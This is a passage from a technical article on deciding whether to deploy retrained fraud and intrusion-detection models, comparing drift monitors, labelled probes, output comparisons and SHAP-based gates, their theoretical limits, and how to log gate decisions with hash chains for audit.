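Simpler drift detectors for tabular data also raise false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of continuous monitoring and found that the population stability index often raised false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 cases. A Bonferroni correction reduced the false alarms but often made the detectors miss real drift.

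To address the weaknesses of single monitors, *FMMO* combines explanations, drift tests and an estimate of accuracy based on the model's confidence. It raises an alert when any of them signals a problem, which will catch more faults but also cause more false alarms.

All these alarms concern the version already in use, so none of them tests the candidate.

### Testing the candidate on 32 labelled cases

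The most detailed evidence on that decision comes from Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, who studied updates to network intrusion detectors in September 2026. They compared several rules for deploying a candidate, none of which used SHAP, on three public datasets (CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT).

The simplest rule deployed every candidate. Another compared the candidate with the incumbent on a labelled probe of 32 recent network connections, half of them attacks, and deployed the candidate if it did at least as well. A strict version also rejected ties. Each rule was scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless traffic passed.

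In one experiment, the traffic did not change, so there was nothing to gain from updating. The incumbent had trained on 2,000 connections of each class. The table shows the effect of each rule in percentage points, compared with never updating.

| Dataset | Deploy all, candidates trained on 512 per class | Strict probe, same candidates | Deploy all, candidates trained on 2,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
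| CICIDS2017 | −1.70 | −0.03 | +0.19 |
| UNSW-NB15 | −0.65 | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| ToN-IoT | −0.24 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The probe prevented most of the loss when candidates were trained on a quarter as much data as the incumbent. When they were trained on the same amount, there was almost no loss to prevent, and neither version of the probe gave a significant benefit.

The way the candidate was built mattered even more. In an earlier set-up, every candidate reused the input scaling fitted for the original model. When traffic in ToN-IoT changed gradually, deploying every candidate lowered balanced accuracy by 4.95 points, and the ordinary probe recovered all the loss. Deploying candidates with their own scaling raised balanced accuracy by 1.03 points without any probe. An operator may therefore gain more from fixing the training pipeline than from adding a gate.

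When traffic changed and candidates had as much data as the incumbent, deploying every candidate beat never updating by 7.10, 3.90 and 1.06 points on the three datasets. The probe again added no significant benefit, and the strict version slightly reduced performance on UNSW-NB15.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also tested rules that need no labels from current traffic. One of these, ATC, is calibrated on 512 labelled connections when the model is trained, then estimates each version's accuracy from the confidence of its predictions. With the weaker candidates and unchanging traffic, ATC beat deploying everything by 1.65, 0.25 and 0.26 points, roughly as much as the strict probe did in a separate set of runs. But when the traffic changed in CICIDS2017, ATC lost 1.82 points by rejecting useful updates. A SHAP gate would have to do better than ATC to justify its extra computation.

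The size of the data drift did not predict how much an update helped. Across 250 drift alarms, the researchers compared each candidate's later advantage over the incumbent with the incumbent's recent accuracy and with the drift score. The correlation with recent accuracy was about −0.7 within each dataset, so updates helped most when the incumbent was already doing badly. The correlation with the drift score was between −0.01 and 0.05. Nobody has made the same comparison for attribution differences.

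Deploying every candidate did no net harm in the 13 replays of real traffic, which also show that a cautious gate can reduce the gains from updating. In one replay, a detector trained on Wednesday's traffic met new kinds of attack on Friday, and its balanced accuracy was only 51.8%. Deploying every update raised it by 35.3 points, while screening updates with the ordinary probe raised it by 27.6, because the probe rejected or delayed some badly needed repairs.

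In two UNSW-NB15 replays where the incumbent still had a balanced accuracy of 83% or 84%, the strict probe beat deploying every candidate by 2.8 and 1.3 points. Thirteen replays of public datasets are too few to estimate how often updates cause harm in practice, and a good average can hide a single bad candidate.

An attribution gate could do harm in the same situation as the probe, and perhaps more, because a candidate that responds well to new attacks can fail the gate. The probe might at least detect that the candidate catches more attacks.

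The probe handled rare events poorly here too. When attacks made up only 1% of traffic and the researchers drew the 32 connections at random, the protection disappeared.

### Comparing outputs without attributions

An operator without labels can also compare the two versions' outputs. *TRACE*, from February 2026, turns this into a deployment gate with the score

score = M + L × W

where M is the average distance between the old and new models' outputs on the new data, W is how far the inputs have moved, and L is how sharply the new model's error can respond to a small change in its input. A higher score is supposed to mean a greater risk of harm on the old data. The score uses no SHAP values.

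The test used an image classifier trained on photographs and 20 candidate updates made by training it further on sketches. An update counted as harmful if it raised the model's loss, a measure of error, on photographs by more than a set limit. The rank correlation between the score and the size of the change in loss was 0.944. With the limit at 0.13, 11 of the 20 candidates were harmful, and all 11 scored higher than every harmless candidate.

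A baseline that used only the model's average confidence did nearly as well as the score. Its rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.874. At one limit, the score always ranked a random harmful candidate above a random harmless one, while the baseline did so 98% of the time. The methods tied at two other limits.

The data-shift part of the score contributed little here because W was almost the same for all 20 candidates, so the gate in effect ranked them by M, the distance between outputs. Measuring M takes little computation, and most gates could do it.

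The experiment covers only one pair of image collections, and the harm it measured was forgetting how to classify photographs. A fraud team usually cares more about this month's payments than last year's. After concept drift, a large distance between outputs could be a sign of improvement, as could a large attribution difference.

Comparing outputs directly is a natural alternative to using SHAP, which can add information only by dividing a change in output among the features. In the few experiments that used Shapley-based attributions, that division did little to improve detection. FADMON's attributions did only as well as the policy's action probabilities, and in one of Mougan Navarro's experiments, a distance between scores did almost as well as SHAP values. Both experiments kept the model fixed, so neither tested how well these methods help choose between two versions.

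### How many harmful updates would a SHAP gate stop?

No published study appears to have measured how many harmful updates a SHAP gate stops, or how many good ones it blocks. The HAMF study used a SHAP limit of 0.05 in its phishing detector but did not test the limit's effect. The evidence for SHAP gates is therefore indirect, while studies of gates that use labels have begun to report at least how many harmful updates those gates stop.

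In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) tested a label-based gate on hundreds of proposed updates. The usual rule accepts a candidate whenever it scores higher on validation data, even if the developer chose it from several candidates using the same data. This favours candidates that scored well by luck. Sunaryono counts an accepted update as a false improvement if it is no better than the incumbent on separate data. Between 38% and 64% of accepted updates were false improvements when the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, compared with at most 4% when the gain was above two points.

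BRIDGE divides 1,800 labelled cases into three parts. It chooses an update using two parts and tests it on the third, repeating this until each part has been used for testing. It resamples the results 20,000 times and accepts the update only if the gain exceeds a minimum margin in about 95% of the resamples. On 11 new datasets, the share of false improvements among accepted updates fell from 19.1% to 1.1%. On 12 clinical prediction tasks using past records, it fell from 20% to zero.

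The gate also rejected real improvements. Suppose the usual rule accepted 1,000 updates on the 11 datasets, of which 809 were real improvements and 191 were false. Sunaryono reports that BRIDGE removes at least 97% of the false ones, which would leave about six. If those six are 1.1% of the updates BRIDGE accepts, it accepts only about 520. It would then have rejected roughly 300 of the 809 real improvements, or more if it removed a larger share of the false ones. Many of those gains were probably small, but the loss is not negligible.

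*OmniPilot* (2026), which recommends hardware settings for running language models, uses a much simpler rule. It accepts a new version of its prediction model if the error has not risen by more than 0.5 percentage points and the training set has not shrunk. In the one replacement it reports, the error rose from 5.89% to 6.19%. The rule is easy to explain and audit, but it allows small increases in error and, like BRIDGE, needs known outcomes.

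A bank could calculate the missing figures for a SHAP gate from its own records. It would need the stored candidate updates from past nights, the attributions each would have had at the time, and the fraud labels that have arrived since. Suppose 15 of 300 past candidates proved harmful, and the gate would have held 12 of those and 10% of the good ones. It would then have held about 40 updates, fewer than a third of them harmful.

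Even this would leave a lot of uncertainty. With 12 of 15 stopped, the 95% confidence interval for the gate's true detection rate runs from 52% to 96%. The bank would need several years of nightly updates, or a large set of deliberately damaged candidates, to tell a good gate from a mediocre one. It should also run an output comparison and a confidence-based rule such as ATC on the same candidates, because a SHAP gate is worth adding only if it stops harmful updates that those tests would miss.

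## Which harmful updates can leave the attributions looking normal?

A case's SHAP values and the base value add up to its score. If these values all match between two versions for every reference case, the scores match too. A harmful update can still go unnoticed if the operator ignores the base value, compares only averages, or has no reference cases of the kind the update affects. It can also go unnoticed if the harm comes from a step after the scoring, or if conditions have changed and both versions are now wrong.

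### A shift in every score

The small fraud model used earlier, f = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3ac, scores domestic cards at 0.1, foreign cards on familiar devices at 0.5 and foreign cards on new devices at 0.8. Suppose an update adds 0.15 to every score. The increase is the same whichever features are in place, so each feature still adds what it added before and no SHAP value changes. Only the base value changes, from 0.375 to 0.525 with the bank's usual payments as the background.

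At a bank that raises an alert at 0.6, payments with foreign cards on familiar devices now score 0.65, so alerts rise from 25% to 50% of payments. A bank that investigates the k highest-scoring payments each day would see no change, because the payments are still ranked in the same order.

Ordinary retraining can cause such a shift. Fraud teams often discard most genuine payments from the training data so that fraud is less rare. If a team keeps only one genuine payment in ten to train the candidate, but kept them all to train the incumbent, a well-fitted candidate will give every payment ten times the odds of fraud that the incumbent does. That adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to every score in log-odds, and raises a 1% probability of fraud to 9%. The SHAP values would stay the same if computed in log-odds but would change if computed in probabilities.

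A limit on the change in base value would catch this shift, and counting each version's alerts on the reference set would show its effect. But neither check shows which level is right. If fraud has become more common, scores should rise, and the operator needs labelled cases to tell by how much.

### A new threshold

Suppose the bank raises alerts at 0.7 and an update moves the threshold to 0.85. No payment now raises an alert, not even the one that scores 0.8, although the model and all its attributions are unchanged. The bank can detect the change by computing SHAP values for the alert as well as the score. For the alert, the values of the foreign card and the new device both fall from 0.5 to zero.

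That still leaves out what happens after an alert. For instance, a new suppression rule might discard every alert from one merchant. The operator can run the reference cases through the whole policy, including its rules, and list the cases that the policy now treats differently. This doesn't require attributions. If investigators check only the top k payments of the day, whether they check one payment depends on the others, so the operator has to replay whole days. Even a full replay can't show how investigators and customers would respond to the new alerts.

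### A reversed feature

Suppose a software error swapped the codes for foreign and domestic cards in the candidate's training data, but live payments still use the correct codes. The candidate then gives domestic cards the scores that foreign cards should have:

g = 0.1 + 0.4(1 − a) + 0.3(1 − a)c

Half of this bank's payments are foreign, so the base value is still 0.375 and a quarter of payments still reach 0.7. Each feature keeps its mean absolute SHAP value and its rank. The whole collection of attributions is in fact unchanged, but they now belong to different payments. Any test that compares only the two distributions, including maximum mean discrepancy and the classifier test, would therefore find nothing. For the payment with all three features, however, the change is enormous:

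| | Incumbent | Candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign card | 0.3125 | −0.3125 | −0.625 |
| Night | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New device | 0.1125 | 0.0375 | −0.075 |
| Score | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |

Subtracting the old model's attributions from the new model's, case by case, reveals the fault immediately, as does subtracting their scores. An operator who has only a chart of the live system can instead check the direction of each effect, for example that foreign cards have positive SHAP values. This works only for features whose direction the operator already knows, and a reversal can be correct if concept drift has changed the feature's real effect.

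### Cases missing from the reference set

An update might give every prepaid card a score of zero. If neither the reference set nor the background set contains a prepaid card, the software never runs the old or new version on one, so the attributions are identical. When prepaid cards make up one payment in 5,000, a random reference set of 10,000 payments contains two on average, and about 14% of such sets contain none.

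The operator can set a minimum number of cases for each known kind of payment, but this doesn't cover kinds that nobody thought of or rare combinations of features. Even 36 yes-or-no features have about 69 billion possible combinations.

Attributions can also hide a feature's effect on cases that are in the reference set. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example with two features, one of which has a SHAP value of zero on every case in the data even though the output clearly depends on it. This can happen because interventional SHAP values also depend on the model's output for combinations of feature values that never occur in the data.

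One remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately before computing the SHAP values, which creates the missing combinations of feature values. If a feature's SHAP value is zero on all such combinations, the output provably does not depend on that feature anywhere among them. If the average absolute SHAP value is small, dropping the feature has little effect, even when the values are KernelSHAP approximations.

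SHAP values are linear, so the zero result extends to a comparison of two versions. If a feature's attribution difference is zero on every shuffled combination, the change in score does not depend on that feature. However, shuffling can create payments that could never happen, and an update may fail the check because of them. Shuffling also can't create a value that appears nowhere in the table, so it would not have helped with the prepaid cards.

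### When an ignored feature starts to matter

Taly and Sato give an example in which a model fails completely while its attributions stay the same. The correct output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is 1 (XOR). The model has learned to copy x₁ and ignore x₂.

| | Inputs (x₁, x₂), equally common | Correct outputs | Model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
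| Production | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

Accuracy falls from 100% to zero. The attribution of x₂ is always zero because the model does not use x₂, and the attributions of x₁ have the same distribution in both rows. A monitor on the inputs would raise an alarm because x₂ has gone from always 0 to always 1. Taly and Sato recommend monitoring both inputs and attributions.

The model in this example is fixed, but a gate could fail in the same way. Suppose the incumbent computes XOR correctly, but the candidate was trained only on recent cases, where x₂ was always 0, and learned to copy x₁. If the reference and background sets also come from those recent cases, the two versions have identical scores and attributions. The candidate passes, then gives wrong answers as soon as x₂ equals 1 again. Including a few older cases with x₂ = 1 in the reference set would have revealed the difference.

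Taly and Sato also warn about models that add up the effects of their features. Suppose a score adds 0.3 for a foreign card and 0.3 for a new device, and half of all payments have each feature. If the features are independent, a quarter of payments have both. If they start to occur only together, half of payments have both, so twice as many get the highest score. Each feature's attributions still have the same distribution as before, so tests on one feature at a time would miss the change, but a test on the scores would find it.

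### A signal that survives under another name

Correlated features let a model keep using a signal that the operator thinks it has dropped. At the bank described earlier, customers use foreign cards only at night and domestic cards only by day, so a model can use the time of day in place of the foreign-card feature without changing any payment's score. Suppose the bank forbids its model to use the foreign-card feature because that feature is too closely related to nationality. A candidate model that uses the time of day instead gives the foreign-card feature an interventional SHAP value of zero, so it passes a rule that allows no contribution from that feature, even though it stops foreign-card customers just as often.

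A candidate model can also depend on a fragile signal while its attributions look normal. If an operator limits the share of attribution that goes to an outside supplier's data, the candidate model may stay within the limit by relying more on features that another team calculates from the same data. If the supplier withdraws, those features fail too.

Adding up the attributions of known stand-ins before applying a limit helps with both problems. Comparing the alert rates for foreign and domestic cards tests for the protected signal more directly, but the bank then has to keep the forbidden feature for testing. The blanking test described earlier should also cover every feature derived from the supplier's data. Many weak stand-ins that nobody has listed could still replace one strong signal, and only the comparison of alert rates would detect that.

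Correlation can also mislead the people who read the attributions. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a production system that scored access requests for risk. It flagged the right requests, but the attributions pointed to geography instead of the behaviour that had driven the decisions. Engineers spent time debugging the wrong feature, and the audit records contained the wrong reason. The error came to light when changing the geography barely changed the prediction. Pandey gives no figures for this case and does not name the attribution method. If a feature's attribution has moved a lot, the operator can easily run the same test at a gate by altering that feature in a few cases and checking whether the candidate's score changes.

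### What the impossibility theorems rule out

An operator can guard against each of these examples separately, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. It applies to attribution methods that, like SHAP, are linear and complete, where "complete" means that the attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output. It also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

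Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the attributions for a case may do no better than guess how the output would respond to a small change in a feature. For any rule that answers such questions from attributions, the rate of correct "yes" answers and the rate of correct "no" answers add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is the same total a coin toss achieves.

A payment's SHAP values don't show how the model would score slightly different payments. Suppose two fraud models use only the payment's amount. Both have an average score of 0.2 and score a €100 payment 0.5, so the amount's SHAP value is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in both. But one model might score a €110 payment 0.6 and the other might score it 0.4.

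The theorem also applies to using attributions to identify spurious features or to tell people what they could change to get a different decision. It does not apply if the model is known to be linear, because SHAP values then show which way each feature pushes the score. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show that attributions usually fail on real models, but in the experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, SHAP was often close to random guessing.

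Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question, then answering it by running the model repeatedly on altered cases. A fraud team could score each reference payment at several amounts with both versions of the model. This tests only the alterations someone thinks of, but the results are easy to interpret.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases, beyond what the prediction already shows. SHAP values are not informative when the model could be a decision tree of any size, but they are when the tree's depth is limited. The negative result holds for any finite number of explained cases, so a larger reference set does not remove the problem. Fraud models often use shallow trees,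 but they add up hundreds of them, so the positive result for a single shallow tree may not apply.

These theorems weaken the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure, because a non-zero difference between exact SHAP values still proves that the two versions differ. Günther and colleagues also note that people can build models to give misleading attributions, so a gate based on attributions is poor protection against someone who wants a bad update to pass.

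### When the deciding feature gets zero

Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, argue that even exact SHAP values can rank features misleadingly. In their example, a college uses a decision tree to predict how many extra-curricular activities each student will take up. The tree predicts 1 for every honours student, whatever their background or subject. Honours status therefore determines the prediction for an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences, yet its SHAP value for that student is zero.

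Their second tree makes the same predictions except for non-honours students in the arts, whose predicted numbers of activities fall from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3. These are the SHAP values for the same honours student:

| Feature | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Honours student | 0 | 0.28 |
| Urban household | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Field of study | −0.50 | −0.22 |

The zero comes from two effects that cancel. Learning that the student is an honours student lowers the expected number from 1.42 to 1 if nothing else is known, but raises it from 0.5 to 1 if the field of study is already known. So when an update brings a feature's attribution to zero, the model may still depend on that feature. And if the second tree were an update of the first, a gate would detect a large attribution difference for a student whose prediction had not changed.

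Marques-Silva and Huang also checked every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no inputs for the problems on their list. More than 99% had at least one, but none had the complete reversal seen in the first tree, where the only feature that mattered got an attribution of zero and all the others got nonzero attributions.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, propose a replacement that keeps the Shapley formula but sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the college example, honours status then gets 1 and the other features get 0. On 11 datasets, they compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's, using a measure that equals 1 when the top features match perfectly. Its average ranged from 0 to 0.84. But for a classifier, the new values are unaffected by any change in score that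 leaves the predicted class the same, so they would be a poor replacement in a gate that has to detect such changes.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* raises a different objection, that SHAP and many other methods give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose inflation raises the amounts of all payments, and a fraud model corrects for this by subtracting the month's average amount. The average may be unrelated to which payments are fraudulent, but it gets a nonzero SHAP value because subtracting it makes the amount more useful. A reviewer would be wrong to reject a candidate for relying on it.

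### The case for narrower uses

Molnar, in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, accepts such criticisms as guidance for research but thinks practitioners should use imperfect methods if they do more good than harm. For a linear model, a SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, and for additive models SHAP values reproduce the known effects. In Molnar's experience, SHAP and other methods usually give a fairly coherent picture of a model. Molnar calls this evidence anecdotal and considers it infeasible to measure whether the methods do more good than harm overall.

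Létoffé and colleagues argue that SHAP's wide use by scientists, which some cite in its defence, does not establish its rigour. They want the most significant conclusions drawn from SHAP reassessed.

Some critics accept limited uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* makes an exception for narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation, and Günther and colleagues see less of a problem in exploring data or debugging code. Subtracting two versions' SHAP values on fixed cases arguably qualifies, since the result has an exact meaning as a division of the change in score among the features. That supports using the differences to choose which payments a reviewer should look at, but not accepting a candidate because the differences are small.

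### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attributions reveal shortcuts, which are signals that accompany the right answer in the training data but have no real connection with it. Their models classified hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class, and counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. They then compared attribution maps from flawed and normal models, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. The four attribution methods were all based on gradients, and none was SHAP.

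When the tag was present and the researchers knew to look for it, the maps for the hand X-rays highlighted it fairly well, and their similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 to 0.81. The methods were much less reliable for the blur. They also produced false alarms on tagged images, where the similarity between maps from normal models and the ideal map for a flawed model was 0.41 to 0.81, even though the normal models ignored the tag.

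In one comparison, close to what a gate does, Adebayo and colleagues explained a normal and a flawed model on the same images, without the tag, and concluded that the maps did not reliably warn of the flaw. The two models' maps did differ for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. The main results do not include the similarity between two normal models, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the flaw.

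In a separate study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who had not been warned about shortcuts did not clearly reject the flawed model, giving it a median rating of 3 with attribution maps and 4 with no explanation. Among those who had been warned, only the users of another method rejected it, with a median of 2. That method measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names.

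*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposed a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. A statistical test may also detect differences that people can't see in an attribution map, but it has to distinguish them from the effects of random seeds. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of neural networks that classify electrocardiograms, the maps of models trained with different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the models performed well.

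Shortcuts may be easier to spot in fraud data than in images, because a merchant's identity number has its own column and a reviewer can see its attribution rise. A shortcut that depends on a single value, such as the code for a missing address, would be harder to notice. An operator who suspects a signal can adapt the test that Adebayo and colleagues used to identify flawed models. The operator would add the signal to ordinary payments and count how many change from no alert to alert in each version of the model. This count measures reliance on the signal directly, but only for signals that somebody has thought to test.

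### Why the gate's score should stay out of training

A team whose candidates keep failing might add the gate's score to the training objective, so that training minimizes

prediction error + λ × attribution difference

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Candidates would then pass more often, but a pass would mean much less. Without the extra term, a small difference is a sign that retraining changed little on the reference cases. With it, training lowers the difference in whatever way costs the least accuracy, and has no reason to avoid changes in the places the score does not measure. The team would have this problem even if a separate group ran the gate.

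The extra term also penalises useful changes. Suppose a candidate learns to detect a new type of fraud, which reduces its prediction error by 0.02 but gives it an attribution difference of 0.15. With λ at 0.2, the penalty is 0.03, which outweighs the reduction in error, so training would keep the old behaviour and the model would miss the new fraud.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Pandey describes a ranking system that was supposed to recommend useful content but learned to maximize clicks. Clicks rose and measured accuracy stayed stable, while the content became more sensational and fewer users came back. The problem took several weeks to notice. That system optimized clicks rather than attributions, but a pipeline that trained on its gate's score would have the same weakness, and fraud labels would arrive too late to reveal it quickly.

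A team can control what a model learns more safely by removing a feature, or by using a training program that guarantees the score never falls as a chosen feature (such as the number of cards tried from one device) rises. These restrictions hold for every possible payment, whereas a penalty on attributions applies only to the cases used to compute it. A lender may still train for small attribution differences to give its customers stable explanations, but it should then judge its candidates on other evidence, preferably a labelled probe.

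## What should be logged, and what do regulators require?

Suppose an auditor asks in 2028 why a bank rejected an update to its fraud model one night in December 2026. The bank has replaced the model hundreds of times since then, and the analyst who made the decision may have left. The bank needs to have saved enough that night for the auditor to recompute the attributions, see which rule stopped the update, and find out who rejected it and why.

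### What to save

To recompute the attributions, the auditor needs both model files, the reference and background sets, and the explainer with its settings and random seed, because a different seed or background can change the result. The record can identify each file by its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing one character changes the hash, so the auditor can check that an archived file is the one the gate used. The bank also has to keep the files themselves, because a lost file can't be restored from its hash.

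A hash identifies a logged model or rule file more reliably than a name does. SentryFlow's *Decision Audit Trail*, which documents a fraud-screening program, contains an example of each. The program hashes its rule file at every request, so the identifier changes whenever the rules do. But its SHAP record identifies the model only as "xgb_fraud", a label that could stay the same through every retrain, and lists no background set or explainer version. The sample record has a base value of −2.1 and four attributions that sum to 0.33, which gives −1.77 in log-odds, or a fraud probability of about 15%. The record omits the model's own score, so an auditor would need another file to check that total.

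The auditor needs the gate's limits, the alert thresholds of both versions and the test results to see which rule stopped the update. The record should also name the reviewer and give the time, decision and reason. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are inadequate when people and AI share a decision, because many serious failures come from confused roles or poor oversight. The gate's record could also list which charts and payments the reviewer opened, since an approval means less if the reviewer looked at none of the payments on which the versions disagreed.

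The bank should also be able to trace how the pipeline built the candidate. AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's logging rules, recommends giving each training run a unique identifier that engineers can use to reconstruct the whole process.

### A record of one rejected update

This invented record uses the small fraud model from earlier sections, f = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3ac, and the candidate g = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.2c. The variable a indicates a foreign card, b indicates night and c indicates a new device. The hashes are shortened.

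| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | 337; 3 December 2026, 02:14 |
| Hash of previous entry | 5b0e…97 |
| Incumbent | Model 7c1e…40; alert threshold 0.7 |
| Candidate | Model e83a…d2; alert threshold 0.7; training run 2026-12-03-1 |
| Gate rules | File 0d92…6b; hold if any feature's mean absolute attribution difference exceeds 0.05 |
| Reference set | October 2026, 10,000 payments, a41c…08 |
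| Background set | October 2026, 1,000 payments, 36fd…b5 |
| Explainer | Version 2.3; interventional; explains the score; exact, so no seed |
| Base values | 0.375 → 0.450 |
| Sum check | Passed for both versions |
| Mean absolute SHAP values | Foreign card 0.275 → 0.100; night 0 → 0.150; new device 0.075 → 0.100 |
| Mean absolute differences | Foreign card 0.175; night 0.150; new device 0.038 |
| Seed baseline | Seeds 4101–4120; candidate's difference the largest of 21, p = 0.048 |
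| Alerts on reference set | 2,500 → 2,500, all on the same payments |
| Rule that fired | Change limit, for foreign card and night; update held |
| Reviewer | Analyst 12, 3 December, 09:40 |
| Material opened | Attribution table; 20 payments; scores for 8 altered payments |
| Decision | Reject |
| Reason | Candidate misses foreign cards on new devices by day |
| Rollback target | Incumbent 7c1e…40; ran correctly on live inputs on 2 December |

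The candidate had shifted some of the foreign card's influence to the time of day, but both versions raised alerts on the same payments because this bank's customers had used foreign cards only at night. When the reviewer changed the hour on a few payments, a foreign card on a new device still scored 0.8 with the incumbent but only 0.5 with the candidate, too low for an alert. Without the last few rows, an auditor would know that the gate held the update but not whether anyone had found a real fault.

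Accepted updates need the same record, since only they reach customers. When the fraud labels arrive months later, the bank should add the outcome as a new entry that refers to the original, and leave the original unchanged.

### What a hash chain proves

An append-only log accepts new entries but no edits. A hash chain makes it possible to detect edits that someone makes anyway. The hash of each entry covers both its own contents and the hash before it:

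hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of text. If someone later changes "reject" to "accept" in entry 337, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 338. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every hash from entry 337 onwards.

With an ordinary hash function, anyone who can edit the log can also rewrite the chain of hashes. The bank can prevent this by sending the latest hash to an outside party every day, because a rewritten chain would not match the outside party's copy. It can also use hashes that can't be calculated without a secret key. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source governance system for AI agents that uses such a key. In tests, the system handled about 1,800 operations a second with the chain intact, far more than a nightly gate needs.

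The key protects the log from people who do not have it, but anyone who holds it could forge a whole new chain. That includes the operator and any auditor who received the key to verify the log. Quadri writes at one point that even the operator cannot rewrite the record, but the paper's security model assumes a trusted operator who holds the key. Quadri acknowledges elsewhere that preventing such forgery would require several parties to sign, and leaves this to future work.

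A chain also can't reveal an entry that nobody wrote. An engineer might run the gate five times and log only the run that passed. The bank can guard against this by having the training pipeline number every candidate in a separate system, so that missing numbers are noticeable. Deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, but an outsider who holds a later hash can detect the deletion. KYA keeps a separate chain for each agent run, so deleting a whole chain leaves the others intact. A single chain for all gate decisions avoids that problem.

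The chain also doesn't ensure that an entry is correct. If the software records the wrong background set, the chain preserves the mistake, and the auditor can discover it only by recomputing the attributions.

### Storage and customers' privacy

Storing the attributions takes little space. For 10,000 reference payments, 36 features and two versions, the gate produces 720,000 numbers a night. At four bytes each, that is under 3 megabytes, or about 1 gigabyte a year. The bank can therefore keep every attribution as well as the summaries, so an auditor can later run a test that nobody ran at the time.

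Privacy is a harder problem, because the reference set contains real customers' payments. The bank should keep these in an encrypted store with its own access controls and deletion dates, and put only the hash of the whole set in the log. If the bank later has to delete some of the payments, the chain remains valid, but nobody can recompute the attributions exactly. A second, artificial reference set would let auditors repeat at least part of the check indefinitely.

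Hashing card numbers does not make them anonymous. If someone knows the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit number, only 100,000 possibilities remain, because the check digit rules out nine in ten of the million combinations. A computer can hash them all and find the match in well under a second. Attributions can reveal personal data too. In the small fraud model, every foreign card has a positive SHAP value and every domestic card a negative one, so the attribution alone shows whether the customer's card was foreign.

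Retention periods need legal review. KYA comes with minimum retention periods of seven years for the EU's AI Act and six for its data-protection law, the GDPR. Article 19 of the AI Act sets a minimum of six months for logs, and Article 18 sets ten years for technical documentation, so seven years matches neither. The GDPR has no general minimum and requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need.

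### Explanations computed after the decision

SentryFlow avoids delaying the customer by calculating SHAP values in the background, typically one to five seconds after it sends its decision on a payment. But if the bank replaced the model during those seconds, the software might explain the payment with the new version, and the label "xgb_fraud" would not reveal the error. The explanation job should therefore load the model by the hash recorded with the decision.

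An explanation calculated after the reviewer has decided can describe the model accurately, but it can't show what influenced the decision. At an approval gate, the record should state whether the reviewer saw the attributions before deciding or someone calculated them later for an auditor. It should also include every run of the explainer. Otherwise, a team could try several background datasets after a bad update and save only the result that made its decision look reasonable.

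### Recent proposals for governance records

Morgan (2026) proposes an "AI Governance Control Stack" that would combine many of these records. It would store the model version, dataset identifiers, settings and policies as one versioned bundle, log explanations as each decision is made, and block updates that had not passed predefined checks. Each control would have a named owner and a list of the evidence needed to show it works. This is a sensible way to organise the log, and the bundle would prevent a team from changing a threshold without creating a new version.

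The proposal includes an "explanation delta", which tracks how explanations change between versions. Morgan suggests it would help teams distinguish real improvements from unintended changes, but gives no formula, limit or test for doing so. A large delta can come from either, as earlier examples showed, and a delta between logged live cases would also include the effects of data drift. Morgan describes the design as conceptual and says it still needs testing in real organisations.

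KYA's versioning is more concrete. It hashes 18 fields of an agent's definition, including its instructions, tools, model and access level, and requests a review if the hash changes. This would catch someone who quietly gave an agent permission to override decisions. But Quadri lists changes it does not cover, such as a provider altering a model's behaviour or new documents entering the collection that an agent searches. It would also miss nightly updates to a fraud model if the definition contained only the model's name. To catch them, the bank would have to add a hash of the model's weights to the definition, and the definition's hash would then change every night. That would show that the model had changed but not how, so the bank would still need the attribution check.

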